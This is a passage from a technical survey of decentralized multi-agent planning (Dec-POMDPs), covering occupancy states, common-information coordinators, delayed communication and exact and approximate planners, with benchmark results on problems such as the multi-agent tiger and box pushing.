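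The two rescuers show one update. They begin with the victim behind either door with probability 0.5 and with empty histories, so the occupancy state has two entries of 0.5. The opening step has no effect except to deliver the signals, each correct with probability 0.8. Afterwards there are eight entries:

| | Both signals "left" | Only rescuer 1's is "left" | Only rescuer 2's is "left" | Both signals "right" |
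|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim on the left** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Victim on the right** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The top left entry, for example, is $0.5\times0.8\times0.8=0.32$. The planner can compute the expected reward of any joint rule from this table. If both rescuers follow their signals, the expected reward is $6+0.32p$, as before.

In general, the expected reward of a joint rule is $R(\xi,d)=\sum_{s,\theta}\xi(s,\theta)\,R(s,d(\theta))$. Because the current occupancy state and rule determine both this reward and the next occupancy state, the planner can forget how it arrived there. It faces a deterministic MDP whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. The Bellman equation holds again:

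$$V_t^*(\xi)=\max_d\big[R(\xi,d)+V_{t+1}^*(\xi')\big],$$

where $\xi'$ is the updated occupancy state and the value after the last step is zero. Unlike a maximum over joint actions, this one ranges over rules that the agents can carry out separately.

The agents never use the occupancy state when they act. The planner gives each agent a policy tree, and the agent follows the tree using its own observations. The planner needs the transition and observation probabilities to compute the updates, so Garrido-Merchán classes the reduction as a planning tool that needs further assumptions before a learner can use it.

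The new MDP is much larger than the original problem. With two states and two agents that each have two possible observations, an occupancy state can have 32 non-zero entries after two steps and more than two million after ten. The number of joint rules grows even faster. With three actions per agent, the planner has 9 to choose from at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and 43,046,721 at the fourth.

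Some occupancy states can be compressed without losing information. In the multi-agent tiger problem, a standard test, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. At each step, each agent listens for the tiger or opens a door, and opening either door puts the tiger behind a random door. Dibangoye and colleagues consider a first step in which agent 1 listens and agent 2 opens the left door. All eight combinations of tiger position and observations then have probability 0.125. Each agent's observation gives no information about the tiger's position or its partner's observation, so the planner can merge each agent's two histories and return to two entries of 0.5, one for each tiger position.

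Some classes of problem allow the occupancy state to be compressed further. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), it reduces to the state itself when agents see everything, and to a belief over the state when all actions and observations are public. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) proves that a distribution over states is also enough for Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations, such as the Mars rover problem. For two rovers with 100 local states each, this distribution has at most 10,000 entries at any step, however long their histories are.

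### Why the value function is convex

The occupancy MDP has infinitely many states, but its optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex, like that of a POMDP. Once the planner fixes all the remaining rules, each combination of hidden state $s$ and joint history $\theta$ has an expected future reward $\alpha(s,\theta)$. The value of the occupancy state $\xi$ under those rules is $\sum_{s,\theta}\xi(s,\theta)\,\alpha(s,\theta)$, which is linear in $\xi$. There are finitely many deterministic ways to fix the remaining rules, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions.

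In the rescuers' example, let $b$ be the initial probability that the victim is on the left, and let $p=-2$. The value is $20b-10$ if both rescuers always enter left, $10-20b$ if both always enter right, and 5.36 for any $b$ if both follow their signals. One of these three joint rules is optimal for every $b$. The optimal value is therefore constant at 5.36 between $b=0.232$ and $b=0.768$, and rises linearly on either side of that interval. Outside the interval, the rescuers are sure enough of the victim's position to ignore their signals.

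Each linear function is a lower bound on the optimal value at every $b$, which saves a planner work. For example, evaluating "follow the signals" at $b=0.5$ also shows that the optimal value is at least 5.36 at every other $b$. Dibangoye and colleagues use this property to adapt a POMDP algorithm, heuristic search value iteration, to Dec-POMDPs. They report that earlier exact planners could not carry values over from one set of past rules to another, which slowed them down.

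### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

The occupancy MDP suits agents that share nothing, but many teams share some information. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide each agent's information into two parts. The common information is a shared memory of past observations and actions that every agent can read. The private information is the agent's current observation and whatever it remembers but has not shared.

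They then imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At every step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. Each agent then applies its prescription to its private information.

Suppose the rescuers also hear the same public report naming the victim's door. Each rescuer's policy must specify a door for each of the four combinations of report and signal, so there are 16 policies per rescuer and 256 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two possible reports separately, comparing 16 pairs of rules from signals to doors for each report, or 32 pairs in total. Nayyar and colleagues give the same counts for a general one-step problem in which every variable has two values.

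If the report is correct with probability 0.9 and $p=-2$, the coordinator's best choice is for both rescuers to enter the reported door. This is worth $20\times0.9-10=8$, compared with 5.36 without the report. If the report is correct with probability 0.7, the coordinator still tells them to follow their private signals, so the report adds no value.

The agents can carry out the coordinator's strategy without a real coordinator. Each agent has the common information and knows the strategy, so it can compute the prescriptions itself and apply its own. The shared memory only grows, so an agent can also reconstruct all earlier prescriptions from it. Conversely, the coordinator can reproduce any joint policy by prescribing, for each possible content of the shared memory, the part of each agent's policy that applies to that content. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value.

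When a task has several steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state is the original state together with all the private information, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are the data that agents add to the shared memory. The coordinator can plan with a belief over this hidden state, which Nayyar and colleagues call the common information state. Each agent can then act optimally using only its private information and this belief, and can discard the rest of the shared history.

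A method that improves one agent at a time would not find this. If agent 2's policy uses the whole shared history, agent 1 may need the whole history to predict agent 2's actions. The agents can safely discard it only if they all do so together.

The coordinator also does less work than a planner that ignores the common information. Suppose a team with two hidden states receives ten binary signals, all public. The coordinator's belief has two entries, while a planner that chose every rule in advance would need a distribution over the two states and all 1,024 possible signal sequences, which has 2,048 entries.

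The amount of information agents share determines which familiar model describes the coordinator's problem. If agents share every observation before they act, they have no private information. A prescription is then an action, the belief covers only the original state, and the coordinator's problem is the MPOMDP. If agents share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing. Its belief over the state and all the local histories is then the occupancy state, which changes deterministically, and its problem is the occupancy MDP.

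### Sharing with a delay

Many communication systems lie between these extremes because messages take time. Under delayed sharing with delay $k$, all agents learn each observation and action $k$ steps late. Hsu and Marcus studied a one-step delay for finite-state Markov processes in 1982. According to *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), researchers had solved special cases such as delayed, periodic and belief sharing with variants of the common-information method before Nayyar and colleagues gave its general form.

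With delay $k$, an agent's private information consists of its last $k$ observations, because it can work out its own recent actions from these and the known prescriptions. The table gives the size of the coordinator's problem for two agents with three actions and two observations each, and two hidden states:

| Delay | Private observation sequences per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Joint prescriptions | Entries in the belief |
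|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 43,046,721 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 43,046,721 | about $1.9\times10^{15}$ | 512 |

The number of prescriptions grows doubly exponentially with the delay but does not depend on the horizon. Without sharing, it keeps growing this way as the task gets longer. Delays of one or two steps are therefore manageable in small problems, but a long delay is almost as difficult as no communication.

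Nayyar and colleagues' model also covers agents with different delays, and periodic sharing, in which all agents pool their information every $k$ steps. Under periodic sharing, the prescriptions reach the size given in the table only on the step before the agents share. But if agents share only their actions, their private observation histories keep growing.

Delayed signals help the rescuers only if they can wait before entering the building. If they can wait one step and then know both signals, waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay is smaller than the gain from a message, which is 0.64 when $p=-2$ and 6.0 when $p=-20$.

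The best value with delayed sharing is also an upper bound on the best value when agents never communicate, because extra information never lowers the best value. Ooi and Wornell used this idea in 1996 to bound the performance of several senders that share one channel, where only one packet can get through at a time. A shorter delay makes the bound easier to compute but usually looser.

### Fixing one agent's rule at a time

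Even with an occupancy state, the planner must find the best joint rule for all agents at every step. A backup, which applies the Bellman equation once at one occupancy state, can require comparing a doubly exponential number of joint rules. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, reduce this work by letting the planner choose the agents' rules in sequence.

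A joint maximum can be taken one agent at a time, so for two agents $\max_{(d_1,d_2)}=\max_{d_1}\max_{d_2}$. Peralez and colleagues use this to convert a Dec-POMDP into another in which only one agent moves at a time. Each original step becomes $n$ smaller steps, one for each agent. The first $n-1$ moves give no reward or observations, and the state only records the actions taken. After the last agent moves, the team receives the original reward, the world changes and the agents receive their observations. They prove that an optimal joint policy for this sequential problem is also optimal for the original one.

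The sequence exists only in the planner's calculations. The agents still act simultaneously, and agent 2 does not see agent 1's action. When the planner chooses agent 2's rule, it knows agent 1's rule but not which history agent 1 will have.

The reduction in computation comes from the linear functions that make up the value function. Suppose the planner uses one such function to value everything that follows agent 1's move. The function fixes all later rules, including agent 2's rule for the same step, so the expected total is a sum over agent 1's own histories, and the planner can choose the best action for each history separately. With eight histories per agent and three actions, this takes 24 comparisons per agent, or 48 for two agents, whereas comparing all joint rules would mean examining 43,046,721. Peralez and colleagues prove that the complexity of a sequential backup is polynomial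 in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions.

This does not contradict the NEXP-completeness theorem, because the occupancy state grows exponentially with time and the planner may need very many linear functions to represent the optimal value. In the rescuer example, rescuer 2 has four possible rules, so there are four linear functions after rescuer 1's move. For each function, the planner evaluates two doors after each of rescuer 1's two signals. This makes 16 evaluations, as many as there are joint policies. An algorithm gains from the sequential method if it can find a good policy with only a few of the linear functions.

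The horizon is also $n$ times as long, so a task with 7 agents and 10 steps becomes one with 70 moves. Peralez and colleagues argue that the computation each backup needs affects the running time much more than the number of moves.

They tested the method with an algorithm called oSARSA, which repeatedly simulates a path through occupancy states, using the known model, and keeps just one linear function per move. It sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a poor one. The experiments compared the sequential version with one that chooses all the agents' rules together using an integer-programming solver, and with Dibangoye and colleagues' planner, FB-HSVI. Each run had one processor core, 16 GB of memory and one hour, and the oSARSA values are the best of three runs. The results for two agents and 100 steps were:

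| Problem | Sequential oSARSA | Simultaneous oSARSA | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.78 |
| Meeting on a 2×2 grid | 78.37 | 78.31 | 75.92 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 94.35 | out of time | 94.24 |
| Box pushing | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | not available |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | out of time | 249.92 |
| Shared channel | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.76 |

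The sequential version did at least as well as the other two in every two-agent test with a reported value. The gains were large in box pushing, where two robots must cooperate to move a heavy box, and very small or zero in several other problems. With more agents, the simultaneous version usually ran out of time. For example, it could not finish a ten-step tiger problem with three agents, while the sequential version produced ten-step policies for five agents in the tiger problem and for seven recycling robots.

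Those policies are not all optimal. For five agents in the tiger problem, the reported values are 3.84 at horizon 4 and −5.43 at horizon 8. But the agents could use the four-step policy and then start again, ignoring everything they had heard. Even if the tiger was then more likely to be behind one of the doors, either the same policy or its mirror image would earn at least 3.84 again, so the best value at horizon 8 is at least 7.68. Peralez and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the sequential problem has the same optimum as the original problem, but oSARSA is guaranteed to find it only as running time grows without limit, and one hour was not enough here.

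### Communication that depends on where the agents are

Delayed sharing assumes a fixed schedule, but agents often lose contact for reasons that depend on their situation. A rover behind a hill cannot send messages until it moves, and its teammates may have to decide whether a detour to regain contact is worth the time. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray model this with the semi-decentralised POMDP (SDec-POMDP) in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026). It adds to the Dec-POMDP a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait before it can communicate. This distribution may depend on the state and the agents' actions. Agents that can communicate at the same time put their complete histories on a common blackboard and choose their actions together, while the others act on what they remember.

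If communication always succeeds, the model is an MPOMDP, and if it never does, it is a Dec-POMDP. Al-Husseini and colleagues show that the model also covers delayed sharing and messages that incur a penalty. They assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, so agents in contact have the same information. Planning is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP.

Suppose the rescuers' attempt to pool their signals succeeds with probability $c$, and both know whether it has succeeded. With $p=-2$, the best value is $5.36+0.64c$. With $p=-20$, it is $6c$, because they should follow the pooled signals if the attempt succeeds and enter a prearranged door if it fails.

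The exact planner, RS-SDA\*, extends a heuristic search method for Dec-POMDPs. It builds a policy with separate parts for shared and private histories and fills in one choice at a time, always extending the partial policy with the highest estimated value. The estimate weights the values of centralised and decentralised continuations by the probability of communication. Al-Husseini and colleagues argue that this estimate never falls below the value the team can achieve, which ensures that the search ends with an optimal policy. When agents have shared their histories, the planner can replace them with a belief over the state. After eight steps of the tiger problem, this avoids handling 65,536 joint observation histories separately.

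The benchmarks allow communication only in certain situations. In the tiger problem, agents share their histories with probability 0.75 if both listen. Firefighters share theirs when they work on the same house, and box-pushing robots when they stand in a marked area. The Mars rovers have three versions, with contact near drilling sites, near survey sites or along one side of the grid. In a new problem, an aircraft and a boat must meet to collect a patient and meet again at a hospital, and can communicate in a few positions where one has arrived and the other is a step away. The values are:

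| Problem (horizon) | No communication | Some communication | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (10) | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting (5) | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing (5) | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars, contact near survey sites (6) | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars, contact along one side (6) | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars, contact near drilling sites (6) | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
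| Medical evacuation (7) | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

The value of communication depends heavily on the task. Even full communication barely helps the firefighters, so the timing of their communication matters little. In the tiger problem, partial communication closes about 43% of the gap between no communication and full communication. For the Mars rovers, the benefit depends on where they can communicate. Contact near drilling sites helps because drilling requires both rovers at once, whereas one rover can survey a site alone.

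Al-Husseini and colleagues note that the evacuation team recovers about 96% of the full-communication value. This percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The team recovers about 92% of the possible gain from communication, which is still high.

The description of the tiger benchmark gives each agent a hearing accuracy of 0.75, but the value of 15.18 without communication matches the result that Peralez and colleagues report for the standard problem, where the accuracy is 0.85. The experiments therefore probably used 0.85.

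Some communication can speed up planning as well as improve the policy. The ten-step tiger problem took 271 seconds without communication and less than one second with it. Communication can also slow planning, because the plan must cover both contact and isolation. At horizon 6, the Mars problem with contact near survey sites took 143 seconds, compared with 4 seconds without communication, and reached the same value. In the evacuation problem, the planner ran out of its 16 GB of memory at horizon 8.

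## Planning algorithms measured on standard test problems

Planning for a Dec-POMDP stays NEXP-complete even when it is reduced to a single planner's problem, so researchers also measure how planners perform on particular problems. In the usual test, the planner receives the complete model and a horizon and computes a joint policy. Researchers then compare policy values and running times as the horizon grows. The value of any joint policy is a lower bound on the optimum. An upper bound comes from an easier version of the problem, for example one in which the agents sometimes see the state. If the two bounds are equal, the optimum is known.

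### The decentralised tiger problem

The most common test is the two-agent tiger problem, which Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003. The tiger starts behind either door with equal probability, with the treasure behind the other, and at each step each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it behind the correct door with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and both agents hear a random sound. The shared rewards are:

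| | Agent 2 opens the treasure door | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens the tiger's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 opens the treasure door** | 20 | 9 | −100 |
| **Agent 1 listens** | 9 | −2 | −101 |
| **Agent 1 opens the tiger's door** | −100 | −101 | −50 |

With two steps, the agents do best to listen twice, for −4. With three steps, they listen twice, and each opens the door away from the tiger if its two sounds agree and listens again if they differ. At the last step, each agent opens the treasure door with probability 0.7225, listens with probability 0.255 and opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. The expected reward of that step is

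$$0.5220\times20+0.3685\times9-0.0650\times2-0.0325\times100-0.0115\times101-0.0005\times50=9.19,$$

which gives 5.19 after subtracting 4 for listening. This matches the optimum that Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA\**, a paper first published in 2005, report for horizon 3. They also solved horizons 2 and 4. The optimal values from horizon 6 onwards come from Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, where lower and upper bounds agree to two decimals:

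| Horizon | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | −4.00 | 5.19 | 4.80 | 10.38 | 9.99 | 12.22 | 15.57 | 15.18 | 20.76 | 25.95 |

The value sometimes falls as the horizon grows, because the agents cannot stop early and listening gives a reward of −2. At horizon 4, they can earn 4.80 by listening three times and opening a door only if all three sounds agree. Many optimal plans for longer horizons are built from the three-step and four-step plans. Repeating the three-step plan gives the optimal values at horizons 6, 9, 12 and 15, and adding one four-step plan gives those at 7 and 10.

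Other common test problems include:

- **Broadcast channel:** two senders share a channel, lose their messages if both send at once, and receive only a noisy signal of whether a collision occurred.
- **Box pushing:** two robots can each push a small box alone or push a large box together for a much higher reward, and each sees only what is directly in front of it.
- **Mars rovers:** two rovers on a 2×2 grid visit two sites that one rover can sample alone and two that both must drill at the same time.
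- **Recycling robots:** two robots choose between small cans, large cans and a return to the charging station.

### Dynamic programming with pruning

In 2004 Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published an exact method that avoids listing every joint policy. It builds policy trees from the last step backwards:

1. For the last step, each agent has one tree per action.
2. For the step before, the planner builds every tree that consists of a first action and, after each observation, one of the agent's surviving trees.
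3. It deletes an agent's tree if, for every probability distribution over the hidden state and the other agents' surviving trees, another of the agent's trees does at least as well. A linear program performs this check.
4. Deleting one agent's trees can make another agent's trees unnecessary, so the planner repeats the check until nothing changes.
5. It returns to step 2 until the trees cover the whole horizon, then picks the best combination for the actual starting distribution.

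Deleting such a tree is safe because the agent can always replace it without loss, whatever the others do.

In the two-rescuer problem, each rescuer has four possible rules, and the penalty $p$ for splitting up affects which ones the planner can delete. If $p=-2$, following the signal beats doing the opposite wherever the victim is and whatever rule the partner uses. The planner can therefore delete "opposite" for both rescuers, which leaves 9 of the 16 joint policies. If $p=-20$, it cannot delete "opposite". When the partner does the opposite of its signal, the best reply is to do the same, which gives −12.4, because splitting up is worse than entering the wrong door together.

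The planner also keeps "always left" and "always right" when $p=-2$, because they are optimal if the rescuers are nearly certain where the victim is. If the victim is equally likely to be on either side at the start, a rescuer never needs them. Szer and colleagues point out that the method does not use a known starting distribution to save work. It also has to store all the surviving trees, and in their comparison it ran out of memory on problems that theirs could solve.

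### Multi-agent A\* and its optimistic bound

Szer and colleagues search forwards instead. Their method, multi-agent A\* (MAA\*), adapts A\*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial solution. A partial solution here is a joint policy $\delta$ for the first $t$ steps. Its priority is the reward it earns in those steps plus an optimistic estimate of the rest:

$$F(\delta)=V(\delta)+\sum_s\Pr(s\mid\delta)\,V_{\text{MDP}}(s).$$

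Here $\Pr(s\mid\delta)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ after $t$ steps, and $V_{\text{MDP}}(s)$ is the best total for the remaining steps if the agents could see the state. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Compute $F$ for every joint policy that covers only the first step.
2. Take the partial policy with the highest $F$, extend it by one step in every possible way, and compute $F$ for each extension.
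3. Record the best complete joint policy found so far, and delete every partial policy whose $F$ is no higher than its value.
4. Stop when no remaining partial policy has a higher $F$.

The estimate is never lower than the value the agents can achieve. Whatever they have observed, their best continuation from state $s$ earns at most $V_{\text{MDP}}(s)$, because knowing the state cannot reduce what they can earn. Averaging over all possible observations gives the sum in the formula. Every joint policy that the search skips extends a partial policy whose $F$ is no higher than the value of the best policy already found, so it cannot beat that policy. If the estimate were sometimes too low, the search could discard an optimal policy.

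In the three-step tiger problem, agents that see the state earn 20 per step by opening the treasure door together. The bounds on the nine possible first joint actions are therefore:

| First joint action | Expected reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | 38 |
| Both open the same door (two cases) | −15 | 25 |
| One listens, the other opens a door (four cases) | −46 | −6 |
| They open different doors (two cases) | −100 | −60 |

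The optimum is 5.19, so the search never extends the last six joint actions, which begin two thirds of the 4,782,969 joint policies. It extends each of the other three in 81 ways. If the agents have opened the same door, no extension has a bound above 3, since the tiger has moved and the best next step is to listen. If they have listened, 16 extensions have bounds above 5.19, and each can be completed in 6,561 ways. The total is $9+3\times81+16\times6561=105{,}228$ evaluations, the number that Szer and colleagues report.

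In the four-step tiger problem, the MAA\* search by Szer and colleagues evaluated 944,512,102 pairs of policies, about one in 218,000 of those possible, and kept at most 19,752 in memory. The longest runs took several hours on a computer with 2 GB of memory. Szer and colleagues also tried a tighter bound, computed by applying MAA\* to the remaining steps from each state, so that the agents see the state only once. This halved the evaluations in the four-step broadcast channel but reduced them by only 7% in the four-step tiger problem.

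The last step dominates the work, since a joint policy for three steps of the tiger problem has 43,046,721 extensions to a fourth.

### Alternating best responses

In 2003, Nair and colleagues proposed joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), which gives up the guarantee of optimality to reduce computation. It starts with any joint policy and fixes the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' histories. The planner solves this POMDP to find the agent's best response, and repeats the process for each agent in turn until no agent can improve the team's value. That value never falls, and because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the process must end at a Nash equilibrium.

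Improving one agent's policy at a time can work well. In the three-step tiger problem, if both agents start by always listening, the value is −6. Agent 1's best response is to listen twice and then open a door if the sounds agree, which raises the value to −0.28. If agent 2 then switches to the same policy, the team reaches the optimum of 5.19.

However, success depends on the agents' starting policies. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* gives a one-step example in which two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$ and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 begins by choosing $a$ with probability 0.9, agent 1 expects 0.8 from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$. Agent 1 therefore chooses $a$, agent 2 then does the same, and the team stays at 2. Neither agent gains by switching alone, so they can reach 6 only if both switch together. Szer and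 colleagues note that such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

### Exact search in small steps

Later exact planners improved MAA\*. Researchers first solved the tiger problem for horizon 5 in 2009 by merging histories that give an agent the same information about the state and its partner. In 2011 they reached horizon 6 by generating extensions of partial policies one at a time, starting with the most promising.

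Koops, Jansen and colleagues reached horizon 12 in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (2023). Their planner, RS-MAA\*, chooses one action at a time, for one agent after one observation history. In the tiger problem, this gives each partial policy only three extensions, whereas in MAA\* the number grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. The search tree is much deeper, but the planner can abandon a bad partial policy after a few choices. Al-Husseini and colleagues' planner for teams with occasional communication builds on the same method.

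RS-MAA\* computes an upper bound by assuming that the agents share all their observations once, at an early step, and then continue without communicating. This is closer to the real problem than assuming that they learn the state. RS-MAA\* finds the bound by solving smaller Dec-POMDPs with the same algorithm. It can stop solving one early, because the highest estimate still in the queue is also a valid upper bound.

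Koops and colleagues also solved the recycling robots problem exactly for horizon 1,500, where the previous record was 80. In their 2024 tests, they gave RS-MAA\* a good starting policy from another planner, which lets it discard partial policies sooner. RS-MAA\* confirmed the optimal tiger value at horizon 10 in 349 seconds and at horizon 12 in 453 seconds. At horizon 15, its upper bound matched the value of the best policy to two decimals when the planner reached the 1,800-second limit. At horizon 20, the upper bound was 38.28, still far above the value of the best policy.

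### Good policies and upper bounds for long horizons

For longer horizons, Koops and colleagues use two separate algorithms, one to find a good policy and one to find an upper bound.

The policy-finding version, PF-MAA\*, restricts the small-step search in three ways. The agents' actions depend only on their last two or three observations in most settings, and only on the last one in the setting that needs the least computation. The planner extends a limited number of partial policies per step and always keeps at least one that it can complete. Its estimates look one to three steps ahead and use the maximum reward or the value under full information for the remaining steps. These estimates can be far too high, as long as they rank good partial policies above bad ones.

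The other algorithm computes upper bounds by revealing the state to the agents every few steps, which breaks a long problem into short ones. Koops and colleagues ran PF-MAA\* in three fast settings with a 60-second limit and three thorough ones with a 600-second limit. They allowed 120 or 1,800 seconds for computing the upper bounds, and 16 GB of memory for every run.

In box pushing at horizon 100, PF-MAA\* found a policy worth 2,433.51, less than 1% below the upper bound of 2,453.43. The sequential planner of Peralez and colleagues reached 2,366.21. PF-MAA\* took under seven minutes for all six settings together.

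PF-MAA\* does worse when a good plan requires short-term losses, since it looks only a few steps ahead. In a problem where two robots try to meet on a small grid, its best policy for horizon 100 was worth 75.97, against an upper bound of 97.56. In the eight-step tiger problem, it found a policy worth 8.36, well below the optimum of 12.22, because its agents remember too few observations.

On the tiger problem at horizon 20, PF-MAA\* found a value of 29.12 and FB-HSVI, the planner of Dibangoye and colleagues, found 28.75, but a higher value is possible. Agents could follow the three-step plan four times and then an optimal eight-step plan, discarding their earlier observations at the start of each plan. The three-step plan treats the two doors alike, so the tiger is still equally likely to be behind either door when the eight-step plan begins. The total value is $20.76+12.22=32.98$. This beats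 both planners, so the agreement between their values does not show that they are close to optimal.

The published upper bounds also need checking. Koops and colleagues found policies whose values exceed some of the bounds reported for FB-HSVI, so those bounds must be wrong.

### Limited memory and optimistic best responses

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* returns to alternating best responses but limits each agent's memory to a small set of values, called agent states. At each step, an agent's policy uses the current observation and memory value to choose an action and the next memory value. The size of such a policy grows only in proportion to the horizon, unlike that of a full policy tree.

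The planner, RS-CPI, makes two changes to avoid poor local optima. First, it replaces the expected reward of an uncertain outcome $X$ with

$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards when $\lambda$ is positive. In the example with rewards 2, 6 and −10, let $\lambda=1$. Agent 1 now values $a$ at about 1.9 and $b$ at about 3.7, so it chooses $b$. Agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The planner gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so it finishes by improving the ordinary expected reward.

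Second, the planner moves each policy only part of the way towards the best response. A full step makes the policy deterministic after one round, so some situations never occur and the planner can no longer compute how to improve the actions taken there. In the tiger problem, the planner without this second change produced agents that always listen, for a reward of −2 per step. If its partner listens, an agent gains by opening a door instead of listening only when it is more than 90% sure of the tiger's position. One sound makes it only 85% sure, so it must learn to use its memory before opening a door is worthwhile.

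Both changes matter in box pushing. At horizon 100, partial steps alone gave 771.35, and the two together gave 2,352.18. The values of the planners at horizon 100 are:

| Problem | PF-MAA\* | RS-CPI, two memory values | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 120.30 | 206.44 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Box pushing | 2433.51 | 2352.18 | 2453.43 |
| Mars rovers | 234.06 | 252.63 | 265.73 |

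These RS-CPI results are the best of five random starts, with settings tuned for each problem. The values for the other planners come from their own papers, so the planners did not run under a common time limit. The tests extend to horizon 2,000 for the recycling robots, where RS-CPI reached 6,154.56 against an optimum of 6,154.94. RS-CPI's running time grows polynomially with the size of the model and the memory, but the other planners were faster on these problems.

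In the tiger problem, the value at horizon 100 rises from −123.01 without memory to 152.04 with four memory values. Memory makes no clear difference in the Mars problem. Agents there earned 252.63 without memory and 253.93 with three memory values, and the paper reports both 252.63 and 251.95 for two. Box-pushing robots without memory earned 2,228.57, about 91% of the upper bound. The latest observation is usually enough for them, because they can move forward if the way is clear, turn when they meet each other and push when they face the large box.

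Box pushing and the Mars rovers have far more possible policies than the tiger problem, but they require the agents to remember much less. The number of joint policies is therefore a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

### Deterministic dynamics

Planners can handle far larger state spaces if chance affects only the starting state. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic Dec-POMDPs, in which each joint action leads to one known next state and one known joint observation. For example, a robot may not know which roads are blocked, but it finds out for certain when it reaches them.

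IDPP uses alternating best responses. It stores each agent's policy as a finite-state controller, a set of nodes that each specify an action and a next node for every observation. If the other agents' controllers are fixed, the remaining agent's problem, like the joint problem, is deterministic apart from the starting state. The agent can therefore permanently rule out starting states that do not fit its observations. IDPP solves the remaining agent's problem with a single-agent planner designed for deterministic worlds. To get the starting policies, it computes each agent's best response to partners that see the whole state.

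You and colleagues tested IDPP on two problems with two agents each. In the first, agents travel across a grid in which some roads may be blocked, and can learn about distant roads by watching where the other agent goes. In the second, they collect boxes whose positions they do not know at first. The planners had 10,000 seconds per problem. The table compares IDPP with MCJESP, an earlier planner that also uses alternating best responses:

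| Problem | States | IDPP value | IDPP time | MCJESP value | MCJESP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 3×3 grid | about 2,600 | 912.71 | 1.8 s | 874.39 | 159 s |
| Roads, 5×5 grid | over 10 million | 873.16 | 1,707 s | 531.13 | 4,116 s |
| Boxes, 5×5 grid | about 2.8 million | 315.56 | 4,662 s | 237.09 | 8,510 s |

On the 3×3 grid, InfJESP, a similar planner that solves each best response more precisely, reached a value of 918.37 in 24 seconds, so IDPP's policy there is not optimal. No upper bounds are available for the largest problems, so the tests show only that IDPP does better than its competitors. MAA\* ran out of memory on the 3×3 grid even at horizon 10. The dynamics are deterministic, but uncertainty about the starting state alone leads to too many joint histories.

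### Long horizons, small teams and known models

Planners reach the longest horizons in these tests on problems where agents need to remember little. Koops and colleagues count how many situations an agent must distinguish at one step of a good ten-step policy if it uses its last three observations. In the tiger problem, it must distinguish all eight possible sequences of observations, but in the recycling robots problem it only needs to separate them into two groups. In the broadcast channel problem, it can treat all sequences the same, so a timetable fixed in advance does as well as a policy that reacts to what the senders observe.

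Matching upper and lower bounds give the optimal values for both of these easier problems at horizon 2,000. The optimum in a firefighting problem is −7.18 at both horizon 6 and horizon 2,000, so the extra 1,994 steps add no difficulty. Solving the tiger problem at horizon 15 is a greater achievement than any of these results.

Almost all the test problems have two agents, so they provide little evidence of how well the algorithms work for larger teams. The tiger problem has two states and the broadcast channel problem has four. The problems with millions of states have no random events after the start. You and colleagues warn that IDPP is not suitable for general Dec-POMDPs.

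All these planners also assume that the model is exact. If agents follow the optimal three-step tiger plan but hear correctly with probability 0.75 instead of the assumed 0.85, they earn −6.12 instead of the predicted 5.19, slightly less than if they had never opened a door.

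## Learning experiments compared with a known best policy

Agents that have no model of their task can use reinforcement learning, adjusting their policies to earn more of the shared reward. A rising score shows that a team is improving, but not how far it is from the best possible policy. Researchers can measure that distance in games and engineering problems small enough that they can compute the best policy separately.

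### Independent learners face a moving target

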